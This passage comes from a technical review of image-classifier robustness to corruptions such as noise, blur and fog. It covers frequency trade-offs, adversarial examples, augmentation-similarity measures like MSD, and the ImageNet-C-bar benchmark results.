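| Motion blur | 81 | 77 | 80 | 86 |
| Fog | 90 | 72 | 73 | 82 |
| Contrast | 82 | 57 | 77 | 69 |

Noise training raised accuracy by 25 points on shot noise but lowered it by 25 on contrast. Average accuracy rose from 77% to 83%, but mCE fell only from 100 to 98, because it is calculated relative to the standard network's errors, so losses weigh more on corruptions where that network made few. On ImageNet, noise training raised accuracy by about 25 points on each of the three types of noise and lowered it by 10 on fog and 9 on contrast.

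The low-pass network is good evidence that frequency matters, because it was trained without noisy pictures and still got better on noise and worse on fog and contrast. But it also shows that "high-frequency corruption" covers two different problems, which the high-frequency share doesn't distinguish. The filter helped by 5 to 17 points on ordinary blurs and by only 5 to 7 on noise, while training on noise helped more with noise than with blur. This is probably because noise adds false detail and blur removes real detail. A network that doesn't use fine detail loses little to blur, but noise also disturbs the low frequencies that it still uses.

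These losses are much larger than those Rusak and colleagues measured after noise training, where the fog score fell by two points and the contrast score didn't change. The extra JPEG compression in the released ImageNet-C files may explain part of the difference. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested their noise-trained InceptionV3 on those files and on pictures corrupted in memory, without the extra compression. In memory, noise training lowered the fog and contrast scores by about six points each. On the released files, the losses averaged close to zero. Noise training also makes networks more robust to compression, which probably offset the losses, so an official ImageNet-C score can hide this trade-off.

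### How to make a Fourier sensitivity map

Accuracy on real corruptions is an indirect test, since each corruption changes many frequencies at once. Yin and colleagues therefore also tested networks on one frequency at a time:

1. Choose a frequency $(i,j)$ and construct its wave pattern $U_{i,j}$, scaled so that its squared pixel values sum to 1.
2. Add the pattern to a test picture at a fixed strength $v$, with a random sign $r$ of $+1$ or $-1$. The altered picture is $X+r\,v\,U_{i,j}$, and each colour channel gets its own random sign.
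3. Classify many pictures altered in this way and record the error rate.
4. Repeat for every frequency and colour a grid by error rate, with the lowest frequencies at the centre.

On CIFAR-10, the strength was $v=4$, a typical change of 0.125 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Each error rate came from 1,000 images. On ImageNet, the typical change was 0.07, and the map covered only the central 63 × 63 frequencies.

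The standard CIFAR-10 network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Noise training and adversarial training each made the network much more robust at high frequencies and somewhat less robust at the very lowest. In a separate test with random noise confined to the lowest frequencies, the standard network made less than half as many errors as either the noise-trained or the adversarially trained network.

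Such maps take a lot of computation because each frequency must be tested separately. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) instead take the Fourier transform of the network's input gradient, which measures how the output changes when each pixel changes slightly. They found that the frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on the dataset, the training method and the architecture.

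### The same trade-off in other methods

The trade-off also appears without noise training. Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, penalised large differences between neighbouring values in the output of a network's first layer, which suppresses responses to fine detail. Adding the penalty to AugMix on ImageNet-100 lowered the average error on corrupted pictures from 40.9% to 35.9%, but raised errors on brightness, contrast and fog. Error on clean pictures also rose, from 11.8% to 14.8%. *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers* (2022) reports a similar trade-off when a penalty on high-frequency reliance is added to one form of adversarial training. Accuracy improves on impulse and Gaussian noise and drops on fog and contrast.

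The opposite trade-off also occurs. *FastDINOv2* (2025) describes a schedule for training networks on unlabelled photographs that starts with low frequencies and adds high ones later. The resulting networks were more robust to low-frequency corruptions but more sensitive to high-frequency ones.

A network can become more robust to some corruptions without becoming less robust to others, however. In Yin and colleagues' tests, AutoAugment without its brightness and contrast operations improved accuracy on fourteen of the fifteen corruptions, including shot noise (68% to 78%), fog (90% to 95%) and contrast (82% to 95%), and reduced it only on pixelation. These gains may be inflated because the remaining operations resemble the test corruptions, but they show that a varied set of augmentations can avoid most of the losses.

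### Noise and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is a picture with a small change chosen to make a classifier fail. Adversarial training uses such pictures and no random noise, yet it raised accuracy on shot noise from 68% to 83%. Ford and colleagues explain this geometrically.

Treat a picture with $n$ pixel values as a point in $n$-dimensional space, and suppose that a flat boundary separates the correctly classified points around it from the errors. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ causes an error with probability $\mu$, below one half, the distance from the clean picture to the nearest error is

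$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $\sigma=0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, $d$ is 0.23. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, so a typical noisy copy lies $0.1\sqrt{3072}\approx5.5$ away. A classifier that fails on one noisy copy in a hundred therefore has an error more than twenty times closer than the typical noisy copy. Moving the boundary further away reduces errors in noise, and reducing errors in noise means that the boundary has moved away.

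Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test picture, they found the noise strength that gave a 1% error rate and searched for the nearest adversarial example. For most pictures, the distance to that example was close to the formula's prediction. This link is only empirical for clean pictures. For noisy copies, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality guarantees that the median distance to the nearest error is at most $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ for any classifier.

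Robustness to small deliberate changes does not always carry over to random noise. An adversarially trained MNIST network was robust to such changes but was less accurate than a standard network under Gaussian noise (78% against 97%) and when random pixels turned black (28% against 81%). It had apparently learned to round pixels to black or white, which breaks the assumption that the decision boundary is flat.

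The argument also doesn't cover corruptions that behave differently from Gaussian noise. At the highest severity of the contrast corruption in CIFAR-10-C, the standard network was 86% accurate, compared with 55% for the network with adversarial training and 19% for the one with noise training. Ford and colleagues therefore recommend testing adversarial defences on a broad set of corruptions. A defence that fails even on Gaussian noise is suspect, and every discredited defence they tested failed on it.

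### Cases that frequency does not explain

Noise training helps with frosted glass blur far more than with other blurs. In Yin and colleagues' results, glass blur gained 24 points, while the other four blurs changed by between -4 and +6. In Ford and colleagues' version of the experiment, it gained 28 points and results on all the other blurs got worse. The glass blur algorithm may explain the difference. *FenceBox* (2020), a collection of defences against adversarial examples, describes it as applying a Gaussian blur and repeatedly swapping nearby pixels. Swapping scrambles fine detail as well as removing it, so the result has a grain that resembles noise.

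This explanation is plausible but untested, because none of these experiments applied the swapping without the blur. Glass blur also behaves like a blur in one respect, since the low-pass filter raised accuracy on it by 31 points, far more than on any noise. Noise training also raised accuracy on pixelation and JPEG compression, by 17 and 11 points, although neither involves random swapping, so the common factor may be false fine detail of any kind. Researchers disagree on how to classify glass blur. *FastDINOv2* counts it as mid-frequency with the other blurs, while *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers* groups it with shot and Gaussian noise.

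Fog is a more serious problem for the theory. Yin and colleagues trained a network on "fog noise" they had created to have the same average strength as fog at every frequency. The network became more robust to single low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on fog fell at every severity, from 96% to 91% at the lowest and from 74% to 46% at the highest. If the spectrum determined transfer, the training should have made the network more robust to fog.

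Yin and colleagues suggest that networks can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because low frequencies carry most of a photograph's content. Another part of the explanation may be that an average spectrum records only the strength of each wave, not how the waves line up to form a cloud or how the change depends on the underlying picture. Two corruptions can therefore have identical average spectra but look quite different.

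Yin and colleagues also held out one corruption at a time, trained CIFAR-10 networks on all the others they could implement at the same severity, and tested the networks on the held-out one. Accuracy rose from 54% to 90% on impulse noise and from 57% to 85% on glass blur. On fog it rose by less than one percentage point, even though the training data included contrast and brightness, which are also low-frequency corruptions.

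Transfer can fail even between two versions of the same noise. In Ford and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, training on noise raised accuracy on the three noise corruptions by about 28 points when the noise was added in memory, but by less than four on the released JPEG files. At the highest severity of Gaussian noise, the same network scored 57% in memory and 10% on the files, although people can hardly see the difference between the two versions. The drop on JPEG files explains why this network gained so little on noise in the comparison with Rusak and colleagues, but not why their fine-tuned network performed better on the same files.

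### Texture and shape

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues argued in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* that networks trained on ImageNet recognise objects largely by surface texture, which noise, weather and compression easily distort, while people rely more on shape. This explanation often makes the same predictions as the frequency explanation, because texture is mostly fine detail. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* describes the noises, blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression, which overlap in robustness, as corruptions that damage texture, and notes that this agrees with the frequency explanation.

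But a network that relies on low frequencies may not be relying on shape. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on heavily filtered pictures. Accuracy was above 30% even when only the lowest frequencies were left and the pictures looked like blobs of colour. It reached 50% with only high frequencies, which people could barely see. A network can therefore switch from fine to coarse information and rely on colour instead of shape. Sharp outlines are also a shape cue, and they need high frequencies.

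*Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) tested two ways of training networks to rely on shape rather than texture. They improved average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by only 0.3 and 0.8 points. The first helped mainly with blur, and the second with a wider range of corruptions. If reliance on texture were the main weakness, this training should help with most corruptions. Small gains from two methods don't refute that explanation, but they give it little support as a general one.

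### Frequency shortcuts

A frequency shortcut is a small set of frequencies sufficient for a network to recognise a category. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, searched four ImageNet-trained networks for such sets, keeping about 5% of the spectrum for each category. They counted a category as having a shortcut if the network still recognised more than a chosen share of its pictures from those frequencies alone. In the most extreme case, a ResNet-18 recognised 66% of the full pictures of window screens, but 94% when the pictures were filtered.

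Most of the shortcuts corresponded to texture. The networks did better on categories with shortcuts than on other categories in ImageNet-C, although the texture hypothesis predicts that corruption should hurt those categories most. In a collection of cartoons, paintings and other renditions, the networks did worse on the shortcut categories. Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-C leaves much of the texture intact, so a network can score well on it while relying on texture. The ImageNet-C comparison is weak evidence by itself, because the networks were also more accurate on the shortcut categories in clean photographs, but that can't explain why they did worse on those categories in renditions.

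The frequency account also needs correcting for tasks in which the category depends on texture, such as classifying tissue samples, fabrics and types of ground. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (Şirin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found that networks trained from scratch on such tasks relied mostly on a few of the lowest frequencies, which often reflected shading or camera effects, even though higher frequencies were more informative. The mildest level of fog reduced their accuracy by up to 70%, while mild Gaussian blur had little effect. The same level of fog hardly affected a network trained on CIFAR-10.

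When Şirin and colleagues removed the lowest frequencies from both training and test pictures, accuracy under fog improved by up to 40%. Part of that gain may have come from filtering the test pictures after adding the fog, which also removed some of the fog itself. The difference between fog and blur on unfiltered pictures, which this filtering can't explain, shows that predicting a corruption's damage from its spectrum also requires knowing which frequencies the network relies on, and these depend on its training data.

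## How can the similarity of training augmentations and test corruptions be measured?

A network that isn't allowed to train on the test corruptions can still train on images that look like them. In Mintun and colleagues' motion-blur experiment, for example, the overlaid shifted copies clearly look like motion blur. To test whether closer resemblance generally means lower error, they needed to quantify the resemblance.

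Comparing frequency spectra is not enough to measure this similarity, as Yin and colleagues' fog-noise experiment showed. The overlapping score from *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* doesn't help either, because it defines similarity by how robustness transfers, and that transfer is what the similarity is supposed to explain.

### Turning a transform into a point

A transform is any operation on a picture with its random settings fixed, such as a rotation by twelve degrees or one particular pattern of noise. Comparing transforms pixel by pixel would not work, since two samples of the same Gaussian noise differ at almost every pixel but look alike. Researchers who compare images often use the inner layers of a trained network instead, and Mintun and colleagues adapted this idea to transforms:

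1. Train a classifier on clean pictures with only the default augmentation, so that its features don't depend on the augmentations under study.
2. Pass a picture $x$ through the network and record the values in its last hidden layer, the vector $\hat f(x)$.
3. Apply the transform $t$ to the picture, record $\hat f(t(x))$ and subtract the vector for the clean picture.
4. Average this difference over a random set of pictures $\mathbb{D}_S$, using the same set for every transform.

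The result is

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in\mathbb{D}_S}\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big].$$

Each transform is now a point, and a transform that changes nothing lies at the origin. The straight-line distance between two points measures how differently the two transforms affect the network's features.

### Distance to the average or to the nearest sample

An augmentation scheme produces many different transforms, and so does a corruption, so each is a cloud of points. The simplest way to compare two clouds is to measure the distance between their centres. Mintun and colleagues call this MMD, after the maximum mean discrepancy used in statistics. Write $\mu_a$ for the average of $f$ over the augmentations in a scheme and $\mu_c$ for its average over samples of a corruption. Then

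$$d_{\mathrm{MMD}}=\lVert \mu_a-\mu_c\rVert .$$

Their alternative, the minimal sample distance (MSD), keeps the centre of the corruption but replaces the centre of the augmentations with the closest member of a finite sample $\mathbb{A}$:

$$d_{\mathrm{MSD}}=\min_{a\in\mathbb{A}}\lVert f(a)-\mu_c\rVert .$$

An example in two dimensions shows the difference. Suppose one corruption always lands at (4,0) and another at (0,4). A broad augmentation scheme applies each corruption half the time, so its centre is (2,2). A narrow scheme always lands at (3,0).

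| Augmentation scheme | MMD to (4,0) | MMD to (0,4) | MSD to (4,0) | MSD to (0,4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad: half at (4,0), half at (0,4) | 2.83 | 2.83 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow: always at (3,0) | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

Measured by MMD, the narrow scheme is much closer to the first corruption than the broad scheme is, even though half of the broad scheme's training images contain that corruption. MSD gives the broad scheme a distance of zero to both corruptions.

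Which measure is better depends on how networks learn. MMD would be appropriate if a network needed most of its training pictures to resemble a corruption to handle it well. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur and tested them on impulse noise. As they reduced the share of impulse noise in training, MMD grew linearly, but error and MSD stayed low until the share was almost zero. They argue that a few similar pictures are enough because networks can often memorise rare training examples.

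Distances between whole collections of images can mislead in a similar way. In *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, restyling synthetic training images as paintings improved robustness, even though it made them much less like the originals as measured by FID, the standard metric.

Swapping the training and test sets can change the MSD, so it isn't a distance in the strict mathematical sense. In the example, training on the broad scheme and testing on (4,0) gives an MSD of 0, while training only on (4,0) and testing on the mixture gives 2.83, the distance from (4,0) to the mixture's centre. This asymmetry suits the purpose because training on many kinds of picture can prepare a network for one of them, but training on one kind doesn't prepare it for all the others.

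The MSD also depends on the number of augmentations sampled, because drawing more can lower a minimum but never raise it. Mintun and colleagues drew 100,000, while a full training run with AugMix in their set-up uses about five million. A transform with a one-in-100,000 chance of being drawn would appear about fifty times during training, but a sample of 100,000 would miss it 37% of the time. MSD values are therefore comparable only if they were calculated with the same sample size.

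### The test on 512 augmentation schemes

To test whether MSD predicts error, Mintun and colleagues built augmentation schemes from the nine basic operations used in AugMix, five geometric and four colour. Including or excluding each operation gives $2^9=512$ schemes. As in AugMix, a scheme either applied its operations one after another or applied them to separate copies of the image and blended the copies.

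For every scheme, they trained a WideResNet-40-2, a common network for small images, on CIFAR-10 and recorded its error on the fifteen corruptions of CIFAR-10-C. They took the features for MSD from a network of the same design trained with default augmentation only. They averaged each augmentation's effect over 100 images and each corruption's centre over 100 samples, then searched 100,000 augmentations for the one closest to that centre. They did this separately for each severity and averaged the five results. Repeating the calculation with new images and corruption samples changed a typical distance by about 5%.

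The table shows the rank correlation between MSD and error for each corruption. It would be 1 if schemes closer to the corruption always had lower error, and 0 if the rankings by distance and error were unrelated. For the last column, Mintun and colleagues took the features from a different network, VGG-19, as a check, but still measured error with WideResNet.

| Corruption | WideResNet features | VGG features |
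|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Motion blur | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Shot noise | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Defocus blur | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Zoom blur | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Elastic deformation | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Frosted glass blur | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Fog | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Frost | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Snow | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Pixelation | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| JPEG compression | 0.33 | 0.26 |
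| Brightness | 0.27 | 0.08 |

With WideResNet features, twelve of the fifteen correlations are above 0.6. That is strong evidence for a measure computed without the schemes' test results, but the lower of these correlations leave much unexplained, since a rank correlation of 0.66 accounts for only 44% of the variation in the ranking, compared with 81% for 0.90. When Mintun and colleagues used MMD instead, it typically predicted error poorly.

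Individual operations affected the distances in ways that make visual sense. Solarize, a colour operation that inverts some pixels, puts bright pixels where they don't belong, as impulse noise does. Schemes that included it were much closer to impulse noise but hardly closer to motion blur. Horizontal shifts brought schemes much closer to motion blur but hardly changed their distance to impulse noise.

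Mintun and colleagues then placed three published methods among the 512 schemes. They kept operations that also occur in the benchmark, to treat identical and similar transforms alike. Patch Gaussian was close to the noise corruptions, and AutoAugment was close to contrast and defocus blur. In general, the methods had lower error on the corruptions they were closer to. Patch Gaussian was also close to frosted glass blur, which fits the evidence that this corruption behaves partly like noise.

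MMD is still useful for identifying augmentations that resemble only one kind of corruption. Patch Gaussian had a low MMD to the noise corruptions and a high MMD to all others, so its typical training image resembles only the noise corruptions in the benchmark. AutoAugment includes contrast and brightness operations, but its images vary so much that the centre of their distribution isn't close to either corruption.

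### Where the measure fails

Brightness has the lowest correlation. Mintun and colleagues suggest that the features may represent brightness badly because it is a single image property that varies a lot between pictures. Averaging over pictures could make this worse, because changes that push the features of different pictures in opposite directions cancel out in $f(t)$. The correlation may also be low because error on brightness ranged only from about 5% to 7% across the schemes, so chance differences between training runs could reorder many of them. Error on impulse noise varied by tens of percentage points.

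The low correlations for pixelation and JPEG compression are harder to dismiss, because networks can differ widely in how well they handle these corruptions. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, training on Gaussian noise greatly improved accuracy on both. However, none of the nine operations adds noise directly, and the 512 schemes may not have included augmentations close enough to either corruption for the distances to be informative.

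Across the 512 schemes, the correlation between distance to fog and error on fog is 0.68, but AutoAugment's distance to fog did not predict its error. A measure that works on average for one family of schemes can therefore be wrong about a single published method, which is the case that matters most when someone wants to know why a method scores well.

Distance in the feature space also overstated how much a corruption called blue noise sample differs from those in ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues chose it as one of the ten corruptions in ImageNet-C-bar because it was far from ImageNet-C, but it is similar in concept to ImageNet-C's impulse noise. Every augmentation method they tested substantially lowered error on it, and ANT, which trains on noise, lowered it from 68.6% to 35.8%. Mintun and colleagues suspect that the features separated the two corruptions because one adds bright pixels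 and the other dark ones. Including a corruption that only appears dissimilar in the new benchmark makes methods look better at handling unfamiliar corruptions than they are.

When Mintun and colleagues repeated the test on the CIFAR-10 version of the new corruptions, the correlation was still strong for many of them but weak for some, such as inverse sparkles. MSD also doesn't account for every way of making a network robust. Training on Stylized-ImageNet lowers error on ImageNet-C, even though its pictures look quite unlike all of the benchmark corruptions.

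All these distances depend on the features of one network. Replacing WideResNet with VGG lowered thirteen of the fifteen correlations, mostly by less than 0.1, and left the order of the corruptions much the same. The result therefore doesn't require the features and the classifiers to come from the same network design. But both designs are convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, so a very different network might give different results.

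The choice of the last hidden layer is also open to question. Cai, Zhang and Wang (2023), in *Robust Weight Signatures*, trained copies of VGG-16 on one corruption each and compared their weights with those of a network trained on clean images. Most of the difference was in the early layers, where the difference also varied more between corruptions. This suggests that early layers may distinguish corruptions better than the last one, but the evidence is indirect because the comparison used weights, not features.

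### Does similarity cause the robustness?

A correlation across these 512 schemes is weaker evidence than one across 512 independent schemes would be. The schemes are combinations of nine on-off choices, so each operation appears in half of them. If horizontal shifts reduce motion-blur error for a reason unrelated to their appearance, and also happen to lower MSD, all 256 schemes that contain them will support the correlation.

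Variety is another possible explanation. A scheme with more operations produces more varied images, so its nearest sample is likely to be closer to any given corruption, and the variety may itself improve robustness. *Affinity and Diversity* (2020) found that how far an augmentation shifts the data doesn't predict its benefit to ordinary test accuracy, and that among augmentations with equal shifts, the more diverse ones generally gave higher accuracy.

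An experiment by Mintun and colleagues addresses both objections better. They drew 100,000 transforms from AugMix and sorted them by their distance to the CIFAR-10-C corruptions, covering all fifteen types and five severities evenly. They then trained networks on equally sized subsets of the closest, the farthest or randomly selected transforms.

About 1,000 random transforms were enough to match ordinary AugMix training. About 100 of the closest transforms were enough to do better, although using only close transforms raised accuracy by only about one percentage point. Training on the farthest transforms lowered accuracy by about five points.

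Here the researchers chose the distance themselves and kept the number of transforms fixed, so the result is better evidence of cause than the correlation is. It still isn't conclusive, because selecting transforms by distance may also change how strong or varied they are, and a set of extreme distortions could be less useful for reasons other than dissimilarity. A stricter test would match the subsets for strength and variety.

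In the same experiment, training on similar pictures all of the time instead of rarely improved the result by about one point, while training on none worsened it by about five. Training can therefore cover many kinds of transform with little loss in performance, which is consistent with the earlier result for the mixture of impulse noise and motion blur.

Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale their inputs using a stored mean and variance. Mintun and colleagues also took a network trained with default augmentation and used augmented pictures to update only these stored values, leaving the weights unchanged. MSD still correlated strongly with error, though less strongly than after full training. So at least part of the benefit of similar augmentations may come from adjusting these statistics, without the network learning new features.

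### Later measures

Researchers have since proposed several related measures, but none of the studies below tests whether its measure predicts corruption error better than MSD does.

The closest successor comes from *PRIME* (2021), which introduces an augmentation method built from random changes to an image's frequencies, geometry and colours. Its measure compares corrupted and augmented versions of the same picture, whereas MSD averages over pictures first. For picture $n$, let $\hat x_n^c$ be the version under corruption $c$ and $\tilde x_n^t$ one of the augmented versions. The measure is

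$$\frac{1}{NC}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\min_t\Big\{1-\cos\big(\phi(\hat x_n^c),\,\phi(\tilde x_n^t)\big)\Big\},$$

where $\phi$ gives the features from SimCLRv2, a network trained without category labels. The calculation used 1,000 ImageNet pictures, all 75 corrupted versions of each and 100 augmented versions per method. Distances in the table are in thousandths.

| Training pictures | Mean distance | Median distance |
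|---|---|---|
| Clean | 25.38 | 6.44 |
| AugMix without blending | 20.57 | 3.56 |
| AugMix | 17.48 | 2.61 |
| PRIME without blending | 10.61 | 1.88 |
| PRIME | 7.71 | 1.61 |

PRIME's pictures are closer to the corruptions than AugMix's, and its accuracy on ImageNet-C is higher (55.0% against 48.3%). *PRIME* suggests that the difference in similarity may explain the difference in accuracy, but two methods aren't enough to establish a correlation. The size of the difference in similarity also depends on the average used. PRIME is 2.3 times as close by the mean but only 1.6 times by the median, because a minority of very distant cases dominates the mean. Another problem, which Mintun and colleagues tried to avoid, comes from the choice of features. SimCLR trains a network to give similar features to copies of a picture with different colours or blur, so distances in its feature space may understate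 those changes.

The same work contains a more striking case of accidental resemblance than the shifted copies that look blurred. PRIME follows the benchmark's rules and adds no noise, but blending its random colour changes produces pictures that look noisy. Training a ResNet-18 with the colour changes alone raised accuracy on the noise corruptions of ImageNet-100 from 27.3% to 67.4%. Geometric changes alone raised it to only 30.1%, but they helped more with blur than the colour changes did.

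Friedman and Chowers (2024), in *Control+Shift*, independently support measuring distance to the nearest training sample. They used an image generator to create training and test sets that differed by controlled amounts. For each test image, they found the distance to the closest training image, then averaged these distances. For many networks, accuracy fell roughly linearly as the average distance grew. Their images contained no corruptions, so the result supports the general idea but is only weak evidence about noise or blur.

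Their measure also avoids a weakness of MSD because it finds the nearest distance for each corrupted picture before averaging. Suppose a corruption lands at (4,0) half of the time and at (0,4) the other half, and the training set contains both. Every corrupted picture has an exact match in training, so the average nearest distance is 0. MSD first averages the corruption to (2,2), where no corrupted picture lies, and gives a distance of 2.83. Mintun and colleagues reduced this problem by treating each severity separately, but it remains for any corruption that varies widely within one severity.

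Cai and colleagues measure similarity through the weights of trained networks. Starting from the same initial network, they train one copy on clean images and a separate copy on each corruption. They then take the weight change for each corruption and remove the part that points in the same direction as the change from clean training. They use the angle between two of the remaining vectors to measure how similar the corruptions are. On a small version of ImageNet, the pattern of similarities resembled the pattern of accuracy gains from training on one corruption and testing on another. Cai and colleagues compared the two patterns by eye and did not report a correlation coefficient. The method requires training a network for every corruption, which is about as much work as measuring the accuracy gains directly.

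*Estimating the Robustness of Classification Models* (Ho, Pfreundt and colleagues, 2021) argues that fixed test sets encourage overfitting. It estimates a classifier's robustness from how the classifier's own features cluster, without considering augmentations. These indicators correlate very highly with accuracy on corrupted images. But they can't show whether a method scores well because its training images resemble the test images, which is what MSD is for.

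A measure could also do without a pretrained network. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) rate a change to a picture by how far it moves the picture towards training examples of other categories. Their rating can separate blur or noise that leaves the object recognisable from changes that turn it into something else, but it doesn't measure whether two harmless changes resemble each other.

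Similarity could also be measured by human judgement. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, tested 7,718 people on fourteen corruptions and found that some affected human perception in similar ways. But corruptions that look similar to people may have very different effects on a network, as uniform noise and salt-and-pepper noise did in Geirhos and colleagues' experiments.

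## What happened when methods were tested on corruptions chosen to be dissimilar?

Mintun and colleagues tested seven training methods on ten corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C. All seven still made fewer errors on average than an ordinary ResNet-50, but each lost part of the advantage it had on ImageNet-C. Patch Gaussian lost seven eighths of its advantage and AugMix lost two fifths. Most of the remaining advantage came from three of the ten corruptions.

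### Choosing the ten corruptions

The four extra corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied for validation would not have worked for this test, because they are too similar to the fifteen scored ones. Speckle noise is another pixel noise, for example, and Gaussian blur is another blur. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, in *Supplemental Material*, describe how they built a new set instead:

1. They adapted 30 new corruptions from image filters and noise generators available online. These included warps, blurs, colour changes, added noise and patterns that hide part of the picture. Each came in ten strengths, all of which left the picture recognisable to people.
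2. For each corruption, they formed seven groups of five strengths. The error of an ordinary network varied within a group about as much as it does across the five severities of ImageNet-C.
3. They combined ten different corruptions, with one group of strengths each, into a candidate benchmark. They kept a candidate only if the ordinary network's average error was within 1% of its error on ImageNet-C.
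4. They measured how far each candidate benchmark lay from ImageNet-C.
5. They ranked the 30 corruptions by how much each one added to this distance on average, and kept the top ten.
6. Among the candidates made up of these ten corruptions, they chose the one whose average error was closest to that on ImageNet-C.

There are more than $8\times10^{15}$ ways to choose ten of the thirty corruptions and one of seven groups for each, so the researchers sampled 100,000 of them. They repeated the procedure five times for ImageNet and averaged the rankings.

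The distance in the fourth step is

$$d(\mathbb{C}_{\text{new}},\mathbb{C}_{\text{IN-C}})=\mathbb{E}_{c\in\mathbb{C}_{\text{new}}}\Big[\min_{c'\in\mathbb{C}_{\text{IN-C}}}d_{\mathrm{MMD}}(c,c')\Big],$$

where $c$ and $c'$ are corruptions at one severity each. For every new corruption, the formula finds the most similar one in ImageNet-C and takes the distance between their average effects on a network's features. A new corruption therefore counts as distant only if it is far from everything in ImageNet-C. The weakness of MMD with mixed augmentation schemes matters less here, because each comparison is between single corruptions at a single severity.

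Matching the difficulty was necessary because strong distortions tend to differ greatly from everything else. Without the limit on error, the procedure would probably have picked the harshest corruptions at their highest strengths, and any method would have done worse on them.

Mintun and colleagues chose the corruptions using only a network with default augmentation, and they fixed the choice before looking at the results of any other method. They therefore could not have picked corruptions to make a particular method look bad.

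### What the corruptions look like

Three of the ten corruptions add fine or repetitive patterns. Blue noise sample scatters dark pixels evenly, single-frequency noise adds a regular wave pattern, and concentric sine waves add rings. Brown noise, Perlin noise and plasma noise add smoother, cloud-like blotches. Checkerboard hides alternate squares, and caustic refraction distorts the picture as rippling water would. Sparkles adds small bursts of light, and inverse sparkles reverses the effect and is much more damaging.

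None of the candidates that mainly change colour made the final ten. ImageNet-C contains no hue shift, but the measure did not place hue shift far enough from the benchmark's existing corruptions, possibly because an ordinary network's features respond only weakly to colour changes. The selection therefore favours corruptions that affect the network in a new way over those that only look new.

Mintun and colleagues used the same procedure to build CIFAR-10-C-bar for small images. Only five corruptions are in both sets: blue noise sample, brown noise, checkerboard, sparkles and inverse sparkles. The other five in CIFAR-10-C-bar are circular motion blur, lines, ripple, pinch and twirl, and transverse chromatic aberration, a lens fault that separates colours at edges. Both sets were chosen from the same 30 candidates, so whether a corruption counts as dissimilar depends on the images and on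 the network that measures the distance.

### How much of each gain survived

The table shows average error in percent. A method's gain is how many percentage points lower its error is than the standard ResNet-50's. The last column is the method's gain on ImageNet-C-bar divided by its gain on ImageNet-C.

| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar | Share kept |
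|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 65% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 | 33% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 | 13% |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 | 60% |
| ANT (locally correlated noise)* | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 | 41% |
| DeepAugment* | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 | 58% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix* | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 | 55% |

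*Released by the method's developers and trained with different settings.

Patch Gaussian and AugMix are practically tied on ImageNet-C, but AugMix is more than four points better on ImageNet-C-bar. Patch Gaussian also beats AutoAugment by 5.7 points on ImageNet-C but is 0.9 points worse on ImageNet-C-bar. A researcher who used only ImageNet-C to choose between these methods could have picked a method that handles unfamiliar corruptions worse.

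Mintun and colleagues report the increase in error between the two sets, which can be misleading because it doesn't show how much of its gain each method kept. Error rose by 7.3 points for both Patch Gaussian and DeepAugment with AugMix. But Patch Gaussian lost nearly all of its gain, while DeepAugment with AugMix started with a gain almost twice as large and kept more than half of it.

The CIFAR-10 results follow the same pattern, with smaller losses. AutoAugment kept 6.1 of 7.6 points, AugMix 11.1 of 15.9, and Patch Gaussian 3.3 of 10.0.

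The shares for the three released networks are less certain than the others. Mintun and colleagues trained the other ImageNet networks themselves, five times each, but they tested only one copy of each released network and compared it with a baseline they had trained. That baseline may be too strong for a fair comparison. A standard ResNet-50 has an average ImageNet-C error of 58.1% in their tests and 61.9% in *PRIME*. Mintun and colleagues applied all corruptions in memory, without the extra JPEG compression of the released files, but test conditions seem to explain only about one point of this difference, because DeepAugment's error differs by only 0.8 points between the two works.

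If the appropriate baseline were three points worse on both sets, DeepAugment would keep 67% of its gain instead of 58%, the combination 62% instead of 55%, and ANT 55% instead of 41%. All three would still lose a substantial part of their gains.

### Is the new set simply harder?

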